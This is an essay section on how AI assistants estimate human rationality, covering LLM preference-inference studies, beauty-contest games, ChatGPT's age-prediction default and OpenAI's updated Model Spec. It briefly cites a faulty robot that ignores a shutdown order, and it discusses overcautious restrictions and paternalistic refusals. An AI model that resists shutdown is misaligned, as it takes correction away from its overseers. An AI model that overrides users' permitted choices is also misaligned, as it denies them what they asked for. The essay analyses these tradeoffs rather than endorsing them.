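### Reading other people's choices

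In the second test, the models judged how strongly a choice suggests that someone likes a particular sweet. Taking that sweet and giving up two others is stronger evidence than taking it when it was the only one on offer. The models compared all 1,081 pairs of 47 choices. People had ranked the same choices in an earlier psychology experiment, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with that of a Bayesian observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational chooser.

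For choices between sweets, GPT-4o's ranking after reasoning had a correlation of 0.97 with people's and 0.95 with the Bayesian observer's. For choices between electric shocks, the correlations fell to 0.87 and 0.74. The smaller Llama model's ranking for sweets had a correlation of only 0.66 with people's. So the stronger models interpreted choices much as people do, and people interpret others' choices as more rational than their own choices tend to be. Raters who compare a model's answers may therefore miss this error, because they would make it themselves.

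The similarity can be useful. People word requests so that other people will understand them, so an assistant that draws the same inferences as a human listener will often get the meaning right, even if the listener's theory of human behaviour is wrong. But an assistant predicting whether someone will keep to a savings plan needs to know how people actually behave. Liu and colleagues propose training separate models for interpreting requests and predicting behaviour.

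However, a ranking shows only which choices are better evidence, not how much weight a model would give any one of them. An assistant that assumed a β of 0.5 and one that assumed 5 might rank most of the choices the same way, but only the one that assumed 5 would change its plans after seeing a single choice. The gambles also stated every probability, so neither test measures whether a model overestimates what a student or a novice knows.

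### Do newer models expect less of people?

Within the 2024 generation, the more capable models generally leaned further towards the average payoff. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compared several generations, but it tested the models' own choices, not their view of people. One of its questions comes from a classic experiment. People given $1,000 usually prefer another $500 for certain to an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. People given $2,000 usually prefer an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing to a certain loss of $500. The possible final sums are the same in both cases, so anyone who cares only about the final sum should choose the same way twice.

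On six such questions about preferences, the larger and more advanced models answered more like people. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. On ten questions about probability and forecasting, the more advanced models answered less like people and more often correctly. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the answers about preferences more human, and that more data and computing power made the answers about probability and forecasting more accurate.

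The first trend seems to conflict with the results on gambles, where GPT-4o also followed the average payoff closely when Liu and colleagues asked it to make the choices itself. The classic questions are famous, so a model may have learned the typical answers from textbooks, which it could not do for thousands of unfamiliar gambles. In any case, a model's own choices are a poor guide to what it assumes about its users. Both studies cover models from 2024 or earlier, and the several generations released since then may behave differently.

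### Opponents who think less than expected

Games of strategy test an assistant's model of the human more directly, because a player who misjudges the others loses. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the p-beauty contest to assess language models. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closest to a fixed multiple p of the average. If p is two thirds and the others pick at random, their average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others have worked that out too, the best guess is 22, and each further step of this reasoning lowers it. The best guess is 0 only when all the players are perfectly rational and all know this about each other.

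Suppose a large group of ordinary players averages 36, which makes the target 24. A player who assumed everyone was perfectly rational and picked 0 would miss by 24. A player who picked 50 without thinking would miss by 26, so overestimating the others is almost as bad as not reasoning at all. A player who expected the others to reason just one step, and so picked 22, would miss by 2.

However, a language model that gives a low number may be overestimating its opponents, or it may be giving the textbook solution without considering who they are. To find out which, a researcher would have to change the description of the opponents and see whether the number changes.

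People also adjust their play to the opponent they think they have. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), more participants picked zero against language models than against other people. Most of those who did so said they expected the models to reason all the way down to zero, and some expected the models to be more cooperative. Players with strong strategic reasoning were especially likely to switch to zero against the models. An assistant that learned about people only from games between humans would therefore underestimate how far some of them reason when they play against it.

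### Treating doubtful cases as children

Companies have to choose which way their assistants should err before anyone has measured all this. The clearest published choice is about age. ChatGPT uses a separate model to estimate whether a user is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the estimate is based on how long the account has existed, when the person is active, how they use the service and what age they have given. If the person is estimated to be under 18, or the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies extra restrictions. OpenAI justifies them by differences in how teenagers perceive risk, control their impulses and respond to their peers, so the age estimate is a proxy for the user's judgement.

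OpenAI worries most about treating a child as an adult. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), it ranks the safety of teenagers above privacy and freedom when these conflict. Adults whom the system mistakes for minors lose access to graphic violence and to sexual, romantic or violent role play. To regain it, they have to send a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* acknowledges that asking adults for identification compromises their privacy.

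The rule for unequal losses gives a rough idea of how much worse OpenAI must consider treating a minor as an adult than treating an adult as a minor. The Decoder put the number of under-age users at about 100 million a week in March 2026, and by September the company claimed over a billion weekly users in total. If nothing else is known about an account, there is therefore roughly a 10 per cent chance that it belongs to a minor. Treating it as a minor's account has the lower expected loss only if the first error does more than nine times as much harm as the second. The ratio could be lower if accounts with little history belong to teenagers unusually often.

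The two errors also differ in how easily someone can correct them. An adult placed in the teenage version will notice and has a reason to complain, while a teenager in the adult version may prefer to stay there. This favours the cautious default even if both errors are equally common. However, correcting an error can take effort, and the correction is not always permanent. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that a later prediction can move a user from the adult version to the teenage one, even if they gave their date of birth when they joined. The company stops predicting a user's age only after Persona has verified that they are an adult.

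### What the age default does in practice

Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* reports, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the system classified minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time. If that rate applied to all 100 million under-age users, 12 million of them would get the adult version.

There is no comparable figure for adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adult subscribers stuck in the teenage version, some of whom said they would rather cancel than send a selfie. These are anecdotes, but if the system misjudged even 2 per cent of some 900 million adult users, it would affect 18 million adults, more than the number of minors it missed.

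Tests by a children's advocacy group suggest that the default does not always work as OpenAI describes it. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. None of the accounts switched to the teenage version, even after the testers told ChatGPT that they were 13 and it acknowledged this. Because the accounts belonged to testers rather than children, they may have lacked some of the signals that the system relies on. But a plain statement of age is strong evidence, and a system that defaults to caution when a user's age is uncertain should have switched the accounts.

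The policy applies only when the system is uncertain, so it doesn't prevent confident mistakes. Carey's faulty robot similarly ignored the shutdown order because it was certain of its own calculation. A company can therefore say it will err on the side of protection and still run a product that mostly errs the other way for people who have lied about their age.

The value of defaulting to the teenage version in doubtful cases also depends on what that version does. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes stronger protections around self-harm, violence and eating disorders, along with a study mode that guides pupils through a problem when they ask for a quick answer. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. It found that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play but missed more than one in four cases in which it should have referred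 a teenager to crisis support. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating without triggering an alert to the parent. If the protections fail this often, moving a doubtful case into the teenage version prevents less harm than the policy is meant to prevent, but an adult mistaken for a teenager still loses just as much.

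How readily an assistant should treat a user as a child also depends on what the adult version permits. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would allow erotic content, and its mental health advisers unanimously opposed the plan. The Decoder reported in March that the company had postponed it indefinitely. If it had gone ahead, each minor mistaken for an adult would have had access to erotic content as well, so the same error rate would have called for treating users as children on weaker evidence.

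### Instructions as evidence of what people value

For adults, OpenAI's published rules guard against a different error. In October 2026, the company issued a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The new version in effect asks models to do reward inference. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models must understand people's intentions and values because instructions do not cover every situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the Spec explains how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context as evidence of what someone wants.

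*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the spec's passage on how far a model should go in inferring what a user wants. The passage warns against a model that follows instructions only literally or seeks immediate approval, and against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which it calls paternalism or worse. In its example, a user wants to send an angry email and may regret it later. The model can point this out and help the user reconsider, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made.

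This approach combines a modest estimate of the person with a high degree of deference. The model allows that the request may be a mistake, so it does not take the first instruction as proof of what the user values, but it still leaves the decision to the user. The drawback is that people who would have been better off with a refusal get only a warning.

Whether a warning is enough depends on how people respond to it. Suppose 30 per cent of people who ask to send such an email would regret it. Sending a wanted email is worth 1 point, sending a regretted one loses 2, and refusing is worth 0. Sending without comment then averages 0.1 points. If irritation at the warning subtracts 0.1 points for everyone, and half of those who would regret the email change their minds, warning averages 0.3. Warning is better than sending without comment as long as more than one in six of those who would regret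 the email reconsider. If hardly any do, the warning only irritates people, and the case for overruling them depends on how reliably the model can predict who will regret the email.

Mowshowitz objects that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. The email is a fairly easy case, since a short delay does little harm and the user knows the recipient far better than the model does. Choosing between warning and refusing is harder when the user is about to lose their savings or cannot judge the danger. The document keeps firm safety boundaries that users cannot remove, so OpenAI trusts their judgement only within limits. It also lets users override some default behaviour, so they can correct a model that protects them too much.

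The document applies similar reasoning to instructions from developers and OpenAI, including the document's own text. A model should consider what the writers of a rule would have said about a case they did not foresee, much as the robot in Lavaland treats its reward function as evidence of what the engineer meant. But the model should not replace their decision with its own guess. Under a new section on human oversight, a model should also make its errors visible and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. None of this depends on the model's estimate of how rational its overseers are, so a model that underestimated them would still not be permitted to resist.

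According to Mowshowitz, the constitution Anthropic has published for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue, in contrast to OpenAI's rules. A rule fixes in advance which way a model should err. A model that relies on its character can adapt its response more to the user, but its mistakes about that user then matter more. If it shares the bias that Liu and colleagues measured, it may assume a user has a sound plan and give no warning.

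These documents set out how the companies want their models to behave, but the models can behave differently. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests for how well OpenAI's models follow the document, but the company released them in March 2026, before the October version of the Model Spec. To compare the two errors, a company would need to know how often people go ahead after a warning and regret it, and how often a warning or refusal hinders someone who was right.
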